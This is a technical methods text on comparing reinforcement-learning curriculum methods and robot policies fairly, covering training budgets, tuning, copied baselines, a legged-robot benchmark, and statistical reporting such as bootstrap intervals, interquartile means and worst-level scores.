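Some of these can't be equal. A UED method chooses its own training levels, so researchers can at most give every method the same generator with the same range of levels. Policies built on different pretrained models also expect different images. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot policy, also called La-JEPA, with other policies such as Fast-WAM. La-JEPA receives two consecutive frames from each camera at 256×256 pixels, while Fast-WAM receives one frame at 224×224. Forcing both to use one format would handicap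 whichever policy had to change, so it is better to keep each policy's own format and report it.

### Three ways to count a training budget

An equal training budget in a paper may mean that all methods simulated the same number of environment steps, learned from the same number of steps, or used the same computing time. Domain randomisation learns from every step it simulates. Many UED methods simulate more steps than they learn from, because they run some levels only to decide which ones are worth training on.

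Gilewicz and colleagues report all three counts in their benchmark of simulated four-legged robots. The table shows one training run on the Unitree Go1.

| Method | Steps simulated (millions) | Steps the policy learned from (millions) | Hours on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Robust PLR | 1,000 | 797 | 0.7 |
| ACCEL | 1,000 | 786 | 0.7 |
| PAIRED | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

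Gilewicz and colleagues don't count the steps of PAIRED's second agent toward the budget, so PAIRED simulates twice as many steps as the other methods and takes almost twice as long. ACCEL stays within 1 billion steps but uses about a fifth of them to score levels without training the policy. If the budget counted only the steps the policy learned from, ACCEL could simulate about 27% more steps. If it counted every simulated step, PAIRED's learner would get half as much training.

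The chosen accounting favours PAIRED by allowing it extra simulation, which makes its poor results more convincing. On the Go1, PAIRED solved 28.9% of moderately difficult random levels, compared with 34.9% for domain randomisation. The extra simulation matters more on Boston Dynamics' Spot, where the best policies came from PAIRED+BiBC, a variant in which the two agents also learn to imitate each other. The learner therefore benefits directly from experience that isn't counted in its budget. However, extra simulation probably doesn't fully explain this result, because performance on Spot levelled off early in training.

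The practical importance of these differences depends on the simulator. Roughly:

training time = steps simulated × time to simulate one + steps learned from × time to learn from one

Suppose a method simulates two steps for every one it learns from. To learn from the same number of steps as domain randomisation, it needs 20% more time if learning from a step takes four times as long as simulating it, and 80% more if simulating a step takes four times as long as learning from it.

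Rutherford and colleagues faced this problem because their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), simulates many steps to choose training levels. To find levels that the policy solves sometimes but not always, SFL scores each level p(1 − p), where p is the policy's current success rate on that level. With the default settings, it runs the policy on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, or 10 million steps in total. It then keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest scores and uses them for the next 50 rounds of training. If each round used 256 levels for 512 steps, the 50 rounds would take only about 6.6 million steps. Under a budget of simulated steps, SFL would therefore use more than half the budget to choose levels.

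Rutherford and colleagues ran their experiments on graphics processors, where simulation is fast and learning updates take most of the time. In single-agent JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, they gave SFL fewer updates so that it used as much computing time as ACCEL. SFL still performed better, so its lead over ACCEL there can't be due to extra computing time. In Minigrid and multi-agent JaxNav, all methods had the same number of updates. SFL's extra simulation took a negligible amount of time in Minigrid, but it added to SFL's computing time in multi-agent JaxNav, so that comparison is less strict. But some methods were slower than SFL. In single-agent JaxNav, robust PLR was 80% slower and a robust version of ACCEL was about twice as slow.

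The main budget should be whatever is scarce in the intended use. On a physical robot that is usually the number of steps, and in a fast simulator it is computing time. Researchers can also save the policy at regular intervals and plot its score against all three counts. If the same method leads on every plot, the choice of budget doesn't matter.

An equal budget can also be too small for some methods. On the Go1 and Google's Barkour, scores were still rising when training stopped, so the ranking might change with longer training. Clémente and colleagues gave every policy the same training budget for four tasks on a physical robot. One policy, LingBot-VA, pushed a T-shaped block into place in only two of 20 attempts, and Clémente and colleagues suggest that it may have needed more training.

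### Tuning effort

Developers tend to spend more time tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. Choosing settings on separate validation levels keeps the test levels out of the tuning, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. The tuned method does perform better on the test levels, but the same effort might have improved a rival method just as much.

La-JEPA shows how much the choices surrounding a method, such as the encoder, can affect its results. Its policy uses features that V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video encoder, extracts from the camera images. Clémente and colleagues compared these with features from the encoder of Wan2.2, a video generator, on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The table gives success rates in per cent in ordinary scenes, for policies trained only on demonstrations from such scenes.

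| Training recipe | V-JEPA features | Wan2.2 features |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier recipe | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Earlier recipe with a larger policy | 61.1 | 63.9 |
| Final recipe | 85.6 | 72.0 |

With the earlier recipes, V-JEPA and Wan2.2 features performed about equally or Wan2.2 was slightly ahead. With the final recipe, V-JEPA led by almost 14 points, but the researchers had developed that recipe largely with V-JEPA features, so it may suit them better. The evidence for V-JEPA's advantage is stronger in scenes with added clutter and new textures, where it led by 15.0% to 1.3% with the larger policy and by 33.1% to 4.7% with the final recipe.

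A reasonable rule is to give every method the same number of trial runs, choose its settings on the same validation levels, and publish the ranges searched. This favours methods with few settings. ACCEL, as Gilewicz and colleagues ran it, has at least six settings of its own, including how many levels it can store and how large its edits are, while domain randomisation has almost none. A method that is hard to tune is harder to use, so the advantage is partly deserved.

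Tuning each method separately for each robot takes many extra training runs. The benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues took 350 training runs, and 20 tuning runs for each method on each robot would have added 1,400. They instead gave every method the same learning settings, taken from an existing software library for robot locomotion. This prevents them from favouring one method through extra tuning, but those settings may suit some methods better than others. The results therefore rank the methods only at these settings, and a method that did badly might do better with settings tuned for it.

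### Copied and rerun baselines

Copying a competing method's score from its paper saves computing time, but the two papers may have run different tests under the same name. JEPA-WAM, another robot policy that uses V-JEPA features, was trained and tested on only 20 of RoboTwin's 50 tasks. Clémente and colleagues normally use all 50, but they also trained La-JEPA B, the medium-sized version of their policy, on the same 20.

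| Policy | Tasks in training and test | Ordinary scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WAM | 20 | 79.9 | 36.9 |
| La-JEPA B | 50 | 86.2 | 35.4 |
| La-JEPA B | The same 20 | 95.2 | 56.5 |

Putting JEPA-WAM's 20-task scores in a table of 50-task results would show it 1.5 points ahead of La-JEPA B in randomised scenes, but it is 19.6 points behind when both are tested on the same 20 tasks. Most of the difference between these comparisons comes from the choice of test tasks, because the 20 are easier than the rest. La-JEPA B solved 49.9% of randomised episodes on those 20 tasks when trained on all 50, and 56.5% when trained only on the 20, perhaps because all its training was then on the tasks being tested.

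Clémente and colleagues also estimated how JEPA-WAM would do on all 50 tasks by fitting a line to seven policies that had both scores. The estimates were 65.5% in ordinary scenes and 25.0% in randomised ones. They label these figures as estimates in their charts and leave them out of the results tables. That seems right, since we can't tell from the line how well JEPA-WAM would learn the other 30 tasks.

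Rerunning every policy on the same test is better, but the test can still have errors. LIBERO-Plus is supposed to change one factor of a robot task at a time. Clémente and colleagues found that its released software builds each instruction from a file name, which adds stray text to 8,493 of the 10,030 instructions. A robot in a scene with new lighting might be told to put a bowl "on the plate light 1". They reran the available policies with both the released and the corrected instructions. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of these policies.

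| Policy | Released instructions | Corrected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| NowWAM | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| La-JEPA L | 84.1 | 88.0 |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.8 | 84.9 |
| La-JEPA S | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| JEPA-WAM | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 51.5 | 70.8 |

Every policy received the same faulty instructions, but the stray text lowered Fast-WAM's score by 19.3 points and did not change NowWAM's. The released test's score for new lighting therefore depends partly on how well a policy handles stray text, which it should not. The correction also moves La-JEPA L, the largest version in this comparison, from second place to first. Its developers had an obvious interest in that result, so it helps that they published the scores both with and without the correction. Other LIBERO-Plus scores have the same problem if they come from the released software.

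Time limits can change a score by almost as much as the lead in such a table. NowWAM's paper reports 87.7% with the released instructions, but its episodes could run for 400 steps, or 700 for the longest tasks. With the standard limits of 220 to 520 steps, NowWAM scored 86.2%. The longer limits therefore probably added about 1.5 points, compared with La-JEPA L's 1.8-point lead over NowWAM with corrected instructions.

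Such details can change even within one paper. A simulator may run for a few "settling" steps at the start of an episode so that the objects come to rest before the policy acts. Clémente and colleagues used 10 settling steps for their main LIBERO results, 30 in one of their design studies, and none in some earlier tests. They also changed the simulator version, because a newer release starts the episode with a bowl out of place when it should rest on a small dish. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, La-JEPA S, the smallest version, scored 93.4% in the earlier tests and 97.9% in the main ones. The training data and the length of training also changed, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from the settling steps. Clémente and colleagues warn readers to compare scores only within one set of conditions.

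Researchers sometimes have to train a competing method themselves because no published score is comparable. For Faster-WAM, a faster relative of Fast-WAM, RoboTwin scores existed only for training on both ordinary and randomised scenes. Clémente and colleagues trained it on ordinary scenes alone, and it solved 68.6% of ordinary test episodes, compared with 77.8% for Fast-WAM. With the full training set, the two methods' published scores are only 1.5 points apart. The 9.2-point gap may be real, or the new training code may have made Faster-WAM perform worse than it should. Several members of Clémente's team also developed Faster-WAM, which makes a careless rerun less likely. The best check is to reproduce a published score with the new code before using it for anything else.

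A paper also has to make clear which run each number comes from. Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, study transfer to new reward functions in a fixed environment rather than to new levels, but their tables illustrate the problem. They first tested eight methods on all their tasks, then retrained every method with some tasks held out. For a simulated walker, standing is a training task in the second experiment, and all eight methods have exactly the same average and standard deviation on it as in the first. The results on the held-out tasks did change, since ICVF beat SUAF at both running and flipping in the first experiment, but SUAF has the highest average on these two tasks in the second. Most likely, the standing scores come from the first experiment and not from the retrained policies.

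Researchers could prevent this confusion by noting beside each score whether they copied it, tested a released policy themselves or trained the method again. Clémente and colleagues list this information in an appendix, so readers can tell that the Faster-WAM score above is not from the original Faster-WAM paper.

### Fourteen methods on five robots

For their benchmark, published in October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues trained every policy themselves rather than copy any scores. They trained each of the fourteen methods five times on each of five robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, which a Polish university built.

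All the policies use the same learning algorithm, PPO, and the same small network. They don't observe the terrain directly, so they can only respond to its effects on the robot. On each robot, every method simulates the same number of steps (300 million for W01-TEK and about a billion for the others), not counting those of PAIRED's second agent.

A difficulty setting d moves all eight terrain parameters, such as slope and stair height, towards flat ground:

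level at difficulty d = flat level + d × (full level − flat level)

If a full-difficulty level has stairs 4 cm high, the same level at d = 0.25 has stairs 1 cm high. The methods are:

- domain randomisation at full difficulty (DR), at a fixed d of 0.1 (DR-easy), and at a random d for each level (DR-mixed)
- Terrain-CL, adapted from the standard curriculum for legged robots, which makes a level harder when at least half of the simulated robots on it succeed and easier when they make little progress
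- robust PLR and a version of SFL
- ACCEL and three variants, which start from easy levels
- PAIRED and three variants

ACCEL differs from ordinary domain randomisation (DR) both in how it selects levels and in starting with easy ones. If ACCEL outperforms DR, that comparison alone can't show which difference helped, so DR-easy and DR-mixed serve as controls.

A robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and finishes far enough from its starting point. The required distance depends on the robot's size. Most robots get 300 steps per episode, but Spot gets 780 because its top speed is low for its size. The longer limit makes the test more equal, because with 300 steps Spot would have failed about half the levels even if it had walked perfectly on flat ground.

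The main test uses 2,048 random levels at d = 0.25. The held-out test has seven families of structured terrain: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each family has four strengths, with 64 levels per strength, and the strongest go beyond the training range. For example, upward stairs reach 8 cm, compared with at most 5 cm in training (before scaling to the robot's size). The table gives the leading method on each robot and its success rate in per cent.

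| Robot | Best on random terrain | Best on held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow, 91.2 | ACCEL-grow, 59.0 |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0 | Terrain-CL, 45.8 |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL, 34.1 | ACCEL, 33.4 |
| Barkour vB | Terrain-CL, 60.1 | SFL version, 45.2 |
| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC, 17.9 | PAIRED+BiBC, 23.2 |

On the Go1, the Go2 and Barkour, the method that did best on random terrain did not do best on held-out terrain. No method did well everywhere. Gilewicz and colleagues also tested at two higher difficulties, which gives 20 combinations of robot and test. Terrain-CL was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of them, ACCEL in 11 and DR in none. PAIRED+BiBC led every test on Spot but solved only 0.2% of the random levels on the Go2, so testing on either robot alone would have given misleading results for that method.

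The results for the Go1 show what the controls add.

| Method on the Go1 | Random terrain (%) | Held-out terrain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DR | 34.9 | 30.2 |
| DR-easy | 61.6 | 38.6 |
| DR-mixed | 61.2 | 42.5 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 |
| Terrain-CL | 62.3 | 45.8 |

ACCEL beat DR by almost 19 points on random terrain. Easy training levels are enough to explain this lead, because DR-easy, which does not select levels, did better than ACCEL there. Without DR-easy in the comparison, the lead would seem to come from ACCEL's selection of levels. On Barkour, DR-easy also matched the best methods on random terrain, with 59.5%.

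Levels at d = 0.25 resemble DR-easy's training levels more than DR's, which could favor DR-easy. But DR was not among the best methods at full difficulty on any robot either, although it trains on exactly that distribution. This is probably because most full-difficulty levels are too hard to learn much from. Even the best method solved only 19.1% of them on the Go1.

DR-easy and Terrain-CL are practically tied on the Go1's random levels, at 61.6% and 62.3%, but on held-out terrain Terrain-CL leads by 45.8% to 38.6%. They tie partly because random levels leave the best methods little room to differ. Some walking commands turn the robot back towards its start, so even a robot that followed every command perfectly would reach the required distance only about 70% of the time. On flat ground, DR-easy succeeded in 69.3% of episodes and Terrain-CL in 68.6%. The methods differ more on taller obstacles.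 In tests with stairs alone, Terrain-CL's policies could climb steps of about 4.1 cm and DR-easy's about 3.5 cm. DR-easy never trains on upward steps higher than 0.5 cm, so its policies transfer surprisingly far, though not as far as policies trained on harder terrain.

The study uses only one learning algorithm and one network, and a policy with a camera or a memory might benefit from different training levels. Some of the methods are also adaptations. The SFL version, for instance, uses robust PLR's store of levels instead of regularly searching a large new sample, so its results may not apply to the original SFL.

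Gilewicz and colleagues also used the W01-TEK robot to set the range of terrain, so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for it. The range suits the other robots less well. At full difficulty, no method solved more than 5% of levels on the Go2, Barkour or Spot, so the main results use d = 0.25. Even at that difficulty, all fourteen methods were within 3.8 points of each other on Spot. Their ranking on Spot may therefore be weak evidence of how they would compare on terrain that suits it.

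Finally, the researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. With fourteen methods, five robots and several tests, some of the differences they call significant are probably due to chance. The 27-point difference between DR and DR-easy on the Go1 is too large and consistent for this to be a concern, but claims about which methods belong in the top group are less certain.

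## How many training runs, levels and episodes a result needs

Scores vary by chance even when methods are compared under equal conditions. Every score would change slightly if researchers retrained the methods, drew another sample of test levels or only repeated the episodes. Whether a three-point lead is meaningful depends on how many runs, levels and episodes produced it, and many of one cannot make up for too few of another.

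### Three sources of chance

A training method produces better policies in some runs than in others. A score also depends on which levels the test includes, because some are harder than others. And a policy may solve a level on one attempt and fail on the next, because events in the episode or the policy's actions are partly random.

Suppose a method has S training runs, every resulting policy plays the same L levels, and each policy plays every level E times. The variance of the mean score is then approximately:

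variance of the mean ≈ run variance / S + level variance / L + episode variance / (S × L × E)

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean. It measures how far the mean typically lies from the value that unlimited runs, levels and episodes would give.

As an example, take a method that succeeds in 50% of attempts on average. Its runs have a spread (standard deviation) of 4 percentage points and its levels a spread of 35 points. A single attempt with a 50% chance of success has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The levels account for 0.35² = 0.1225 of this, which leaves 0.1275 within levels if we ignore the tiny share from the runs. With five runs, 20 levels and one episode per level, the variance of the mean is:

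0.0016/5 + 0.1225/20 + 0.1275/100 = 0.00032 + 0.006125 + 0.001275 = 0.00772

If two such methods are each tested on their own 20 levels, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of their variances, so its standard error is √(2 × 0.00772), or 12.4 points. If both play the same 20 levels, the middle term cancels, because an unusually hard set of levels lowers both scores, and the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.001595), or 5.6 points. The table gives the standard error of the difference, in points, for these and other designs.

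| Runs per method | Levels | Episodes per level | Separate test sets | Shared test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 1 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 levels and one episode each, that is about 25 points if the two policies are tested on separate sets of levels, and 11 if they are tested on the same set. Using the same set takes no extra work, so there is rarely a reason not to. It matters less with 1,000 levels, because two random samples that large are about equally hard.

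Extra test episodes soon do little to reduce the standard error. In the fourth row, each policy plays ten times as many episodes as in the third, but the standard error on a shared test set falls by only a tenth of a point. With five runs per method, it cannot fall below √(2 × 0.0016/5), or 2.5 points, however many episodes each policy plays. Compared with the fourth row, twenty runs with one episode per level give half the standard error with fewer test episodes, but they require four times as much training. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same limit in image generators. Scoring ten times as many images from one trained model reduced the noise in that model's score by a factor of about three, but did not reduce the larger differences between training runs.

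### What the formula leaves out

The second row of the table is worse than the third for two reasons, although both use the same number of episodes and appear equally precise on a shared test set.

First, the formula omits the interaction between runs and levels. One run may produce a policy that is good at corridors, while another run of the same method produces one that is good at open rooms. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) includes this interaction as a fourth term, interaction variance / (S × L), which more episodes do not reduce. With one episode per level, omitting the term does not change the example, because the within-level variance of 0.1275 already contains it. But if 0.04 of that variance is interaction, the standard error in the second row rises from 2.6 to 3.8 points, while the third row stays at 2.6.

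Second, a shared test set cancels only the difficulty that affects both methods equally. In Jiang's mazes, domain randomisation led PAIRED by about 20 points on SixteenRooms and about 70 on SixteenRooms2, so a different choice of mazes would have changed the lead, even with both methods tested on the same ones. This doesn't matter if the claim concerns only the 20 levels in the test, but if it concerns everything the generator can produce, only more levels will help. When new levels are easy to obtain, it is therefore best to use many of them with one episode each. Repeated episodes make sense where new levels are hard to obtain, or where the analysis needs a success rate for each level.

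Researchers can get a standard error without estimating each variance. If all runs play the same levels, the standard deviation of the run scores already includes the run, interaction and episode variation, and dividing it by √S gives the right standard error for those levels. This standard error leaves out the variation from the choice of levels. In the example with 20 levels and five runs, it is about 4.0 points for one method, compared with 8.8 when the choice of levels is included. A paper should state which of the two its error bars show.

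### How many training runs

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the standard approximation is:

runs per method ≈ 15.7 × (spread of run scores / true difference)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on pretrained models, applies this to a spread of five points. At that spread, detecting a gain of five points takes 16 runs per method, detecting three points takes 44, and detecting two points takes about 99. The guide warns that the spread has to be measured across independent training runs. Using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between episodes of one policy, gives a meaningless run count.

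A spread of five points between runs is realistic for some tasks. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured run-to-run variance for four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data, and its averages for four environments correspond to spreads of about 5 to 6.6 points. The spread can be much larger when some runs fail completely. Gilewicz and colleagues found a spread of 12.7 points for ACCEL-LP on the Go2's random terrain, where some policies never learned to walk, compared with 2.3 points for Terrain-CL on the Go1's.

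Two or three runs are too few even to measure the spread in scores. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, trained every baseline 20 times on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first few runs happened to score similarly.

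Experiments on physical robots often have both few runs and few episodes. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up a ball. With 100 demonstrations, one run of Diffusion Policy succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 0 of 10, then 0 of 10 again on a retest. With 200 demonstrations the order reversed, at 3 and 7 successes, but the better policy succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts when retested six days later. The average dipped at 100 demonstrations, but the paper rightly does not interpret the dip, because two runs per condition can't separate a real effect from chance. The two pretrained policies in the study varied no more between runs than chance would produce. Their training seeds affect only the order of the data and the noise, whereas a policy trained from scratch also starts from different random parameters.

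Changing the training seed does not always vary every source of randomness in a training procedure. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) collected three independent batches of training data and used eight training seeds with each. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and evaluating the same checkpoint twice always gave the same score. Most of the variation came from the batch of data and from unexplained differences between runs, so changing only the seed would have seriously underestimated the uncertainty. To support a claim about a whole training procedure, each run should repeat all of it, including any random data collection.

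The choice of measure also affects how many runs a comparison needs. Reveron-Fonseca trained an agent with memory and one without on a small grid task, 30 times each, and evaluated every checkpoint three more times. About ten runs per method were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the final success rate. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, defined as a success rate of at least 75% in two consecutive tests of 32 levels. For this yes-or-no measure, evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance between runs, and detecting a difference of the same size would take about a hundred runs. With 32 levels, the measured success rate of an agent whose true rate is 75% has a standard error of almost 8 points, so whether it passes is largely luck. Longer tests would greatly reduce this noise, but reporting the success rate itself is simpler.

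### Summarising many games

On benchmarks such as Procgen, researchers train separately on each of many games but usually want one overall number. The mean can depend mostly on one game with an extreme score. If they use the median instead, a method could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing the result.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean instead. It is the average of the pooled scores from all games and runs after discarding the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. With 16 games and ten runs per game, it is the average of the middle 80 of the 160 scores. For the eight scores 0, 5, 40, 50, 60, 70, 90 and 400, the mean is 89 and the interquartile mean is 55.

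Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much a published result would change if someone repeated the experiment. They took five algorithms, with 100 training runs of each on 26 Atari games, and drew small groups from these runs. Median scores remained quite uncertain even with 50 runs. The interquartile mean had much narrower confidence intervals, and far fewer runs were enough to detect the same improvement with it.

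The interquartile mean is still common. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports it together with the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as expert performance. Reporting both is sensible because the interquartile mean hides failures. A method that fails completely in one run out of five may lose nothing, since the lowest quarter of scores is discarded. For example, ACCEL-LP has the highest interquartile mean on random terrain across the five robots of Gilewicz and colleagues, despite its failures on the Go2.

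Pooling also requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can matter more than the choice of average. Gilewicz and colleagues set the worst method on each robot to 0 and the best to 1. On random terrain, the methods span 39.4 points on the Go1 but only 3.8 on Spot, so after rescaling, one point on Spot counts about ten times as much as one on the Go1. They therefore draw their conclusions from each robot separately and report the pooled scores only for completeness. When every score is a success rate on a single test set, the ordinary mean is usually the better main result to report, because it includes the levels and runs that went badly.

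### Bootstrap intervals

Any of these averages needs an interval. The bootstrap estimates one by treating the available runs as a stand-in for all the runs that could have happened. Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified version:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there are, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean, or any other summary, from the drawn runs.
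3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

These intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. For a single game, this is because resampling three runs can never produce a run worse than the worst of the three. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends bootstrap intervals for summaries across tasks.

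The procedure has to change when one policy plays all the levels. In the Atari experiments, each game has its own training runs, so step 1 can draw runs separately for each game. In a test on held-out levels, a weak run lowers the scores on all the levels. Drawing runs separately for each level would mix good and bad runs and average out the differences between them. In the earlier example with five runs and 1,000 levels, this would give one method a standard error of about 0.5 points on those levels instead of the correct 1.9. Each draw should therefore take a whole run with all its levels. If the claim extends to new levels, the researcher should resample the levels as well.

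Stratified intervals also treat the choice of games or tasks as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty that comes from that choice. Omi and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 57 continuous-control datasets, then repeated the comparison on random subsets. The winner differed from that of the full collection on both summary measures in 24.7% of subsets with ten datasets and 15.5% of subsets with 20. More training runs on the same ten datasets would narrow the intervals, but they would not fix a wrong winner that resulted from the choice of datasets.

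Checking whether two methods' intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test of whether their scores differ. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 is already significant at the 5% level. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference. This is even more important when the methods share a test set, because separate intervals that allow for the choice of levels include variation in difficulty that cancels in the comparison.

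### Probability of improvement

The probability of improvement is how likely the new method is to score higher than the other when each is trained once on the same randomly chosen task. For each task, it is the share of all possible pairs of runs, one from each method, that the new method wins, with ties counted as half a win. These shares are then averaged over the tasks. A value of 50% means that neither method tends to win.

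When Agarwal and colleagues applied this to published Procgen results, several claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%. For UCB-DrAC, which its developers had presented as better than PLR (the predecessor of robust PLR), the probability was 40% to 50%.

A probability of improvement of 64% means that a single run of the new method has a 64% chance of beating a single run of the other, not that researchers can be 64% sure the new method is better. If the new method's true lead is two points and both methods' scores have a standard deviation of four points across runs, the new method wins about 64% of single comparisons. A thousand runs would make that estimate more precise but would not push it toward 100%. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the lead. A method that gains one point on every task in every run scores 100%, just like one that gains 50 points. The measure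 is most useful when reported with an average, for someone who can train only once.

### Scores on the worst levels

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score on the worst x% of levels, for example the worst 1%. Rutherford and colleagues calculate it separately for each training run. They first run ten episodes on each of 10,000 sampled solvable levels to find the ones where the policy does worst. They then run fresh episodes on those levels and report the average success rate from the fresh episodes only.

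In a single-agent robot navigation task, all methods had similar average results over the full sample of levels, but the policies trained with SFL did better on their own worst levels than the other policies did on theirs.

Without the fresh episodes, the score would be too low, as in the earlier example where every level had a true success rate of 0.5 and got four episodes, yet the worst quarter appeared to score 0.19. Chance alone produces that figure. The policy will fail all four episodes on 1/16 of the levels (6.25%) and succeed exactly once on 4/16 (25%). The worst quarter then consists of all the levels with no success, plus enough levels with one success to fill the remaining 18.75%. Its apparent success rate is:

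(0.0625 × 0 + 0.1875 × 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.1875

Ten episodes per level reduce the bias, but the worst quarter of levels would still appear to score 0.30, and the worst 1% only 0.09. The bias grows as the share of levels gets smaller.

Fresh episodes leave a smaller error in the other direction. Suppose a policy always fails on 10% of levels and succeeds half the time on the rest. After four episodes, another 5.6% of levels will also show no success, so the researcher can't tell them apart from the levels the policy always fails. If the researcher selects 10% of all levels from those with no success, about a third of the selection will be ordinary levels, and the fresh score will be 0.18 instead of zero. With ten episodes in the first round, it would be below 0.01. Extra episodes therefore help identify the worst levels, even though they make a mean score only slightly more precise.

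Gilewicz and colleagues ranked levels on one pass of four episodes and scored them on another. On the Go1 robot, domain randomisation solved 34.9% of random levels and 27.4% of the worst-ranked quarter. On the W01-TEK, the figures were 84.5% and 84.6%. A policy's true success rate cannot be higher on its worst levels than on average, so the W01-TEK ranking contained almost no information. Either the levels were about equally hard for that robot, or the differences were too small for four episodes to detect.

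### Comparing methods level by level

Two methods with the same average may succeed on different levels. If one always solves the first half of the test set and never the second, and the other does the reverse, both score 50%. To detect this, Rutherford and colleagues draw a grid in which each cell counts the levels with a given pair of solve rates, such as 80% for one method and 30% for the other. Both methods solve the levels on the diagonal equally often.

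Points away from the diagonal are easy to overinterpret. Gilewicz and colleagues ran 40 episodes per level for each method, eight from each of five runs. With that many episodes, if two policies both had a true success rate of 50% on every level, their measured rates would still differ by an average of about 9 percentage points per level. Each policy would appear to win about 45% of the levels, with ties on the remaining 10%, so a report that one method wins on 900 of 2,000 levels means little by itself.

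Gilewicz and colleagues calculate this reference for their data. For each level, they assume that both methods' true success rate is the average of the two measured rates, and calculate how large a difference chance would produce in 40 episodes. They average this over the levels and compare it with the measured differences. If the two match, the methods can't be told apart on individual levels.

Differences larger than the reference may still not come from the training method, because the reference covers only the randomness of episodes. Two sets of five runs of the same method would also differ by more than the reference, since each run produces a policy with its own strengths. A stricter check is to split the ten runs into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and recalculate the level-by-level difference for each split. If the split by method doesn't stand out, the differences could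 come from which runs happened to succeed.

### Why no significant difference does not mean equal

Gilewicz and colleagues put a method in the top group for a robot if it has the best average or is not significantly below the best. They state that being in the same group does not show that methods perform equally well, and the W01-TEK results illustrate why. ACCEL-grow had the best average on random terrain.

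| Method | Success rate and run spread (%) | In the top group? | Approximate 95% interval for the shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL-grow | 91.2 ± 0.4 | Yes | – |
| DR-easy | 90.2 ± 0.7 | No | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| PAIRED+BiBC | 70.3 ± 26.4 | Yes | −12 to 54 |

The intervals in the last column follow from the averages and spreads. DR-easy is almost certainly within two points of the best method, but its runs are so consistent that even this small gap puts it outside the top group. PAIRED+BiBC is in the group because its runs vary so much that we can't rule out either a tie with the best method or a shortfall of 50 points. DR-easy is therefore the safer choice in practice.

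Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests partly for this reason and prefer intervals, which show both the size of a difference and its uncertainty. But intervals don't solve the problem of multiple comparisons. Fourteen methods form 91 pairs, and if all the methods were equal, about four or five pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, either by widening the intervals according to the number of comparisons or by controlling the expected share of false discoveries.

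To claim that two methods are equally good, researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. In the example with five runs per method and 1,000 shared levels, the interval extends about six points in each direction, so even identical averages would not show that the methods are within five points of each other. For a margin of two points, each method would need more than 30 training runs.
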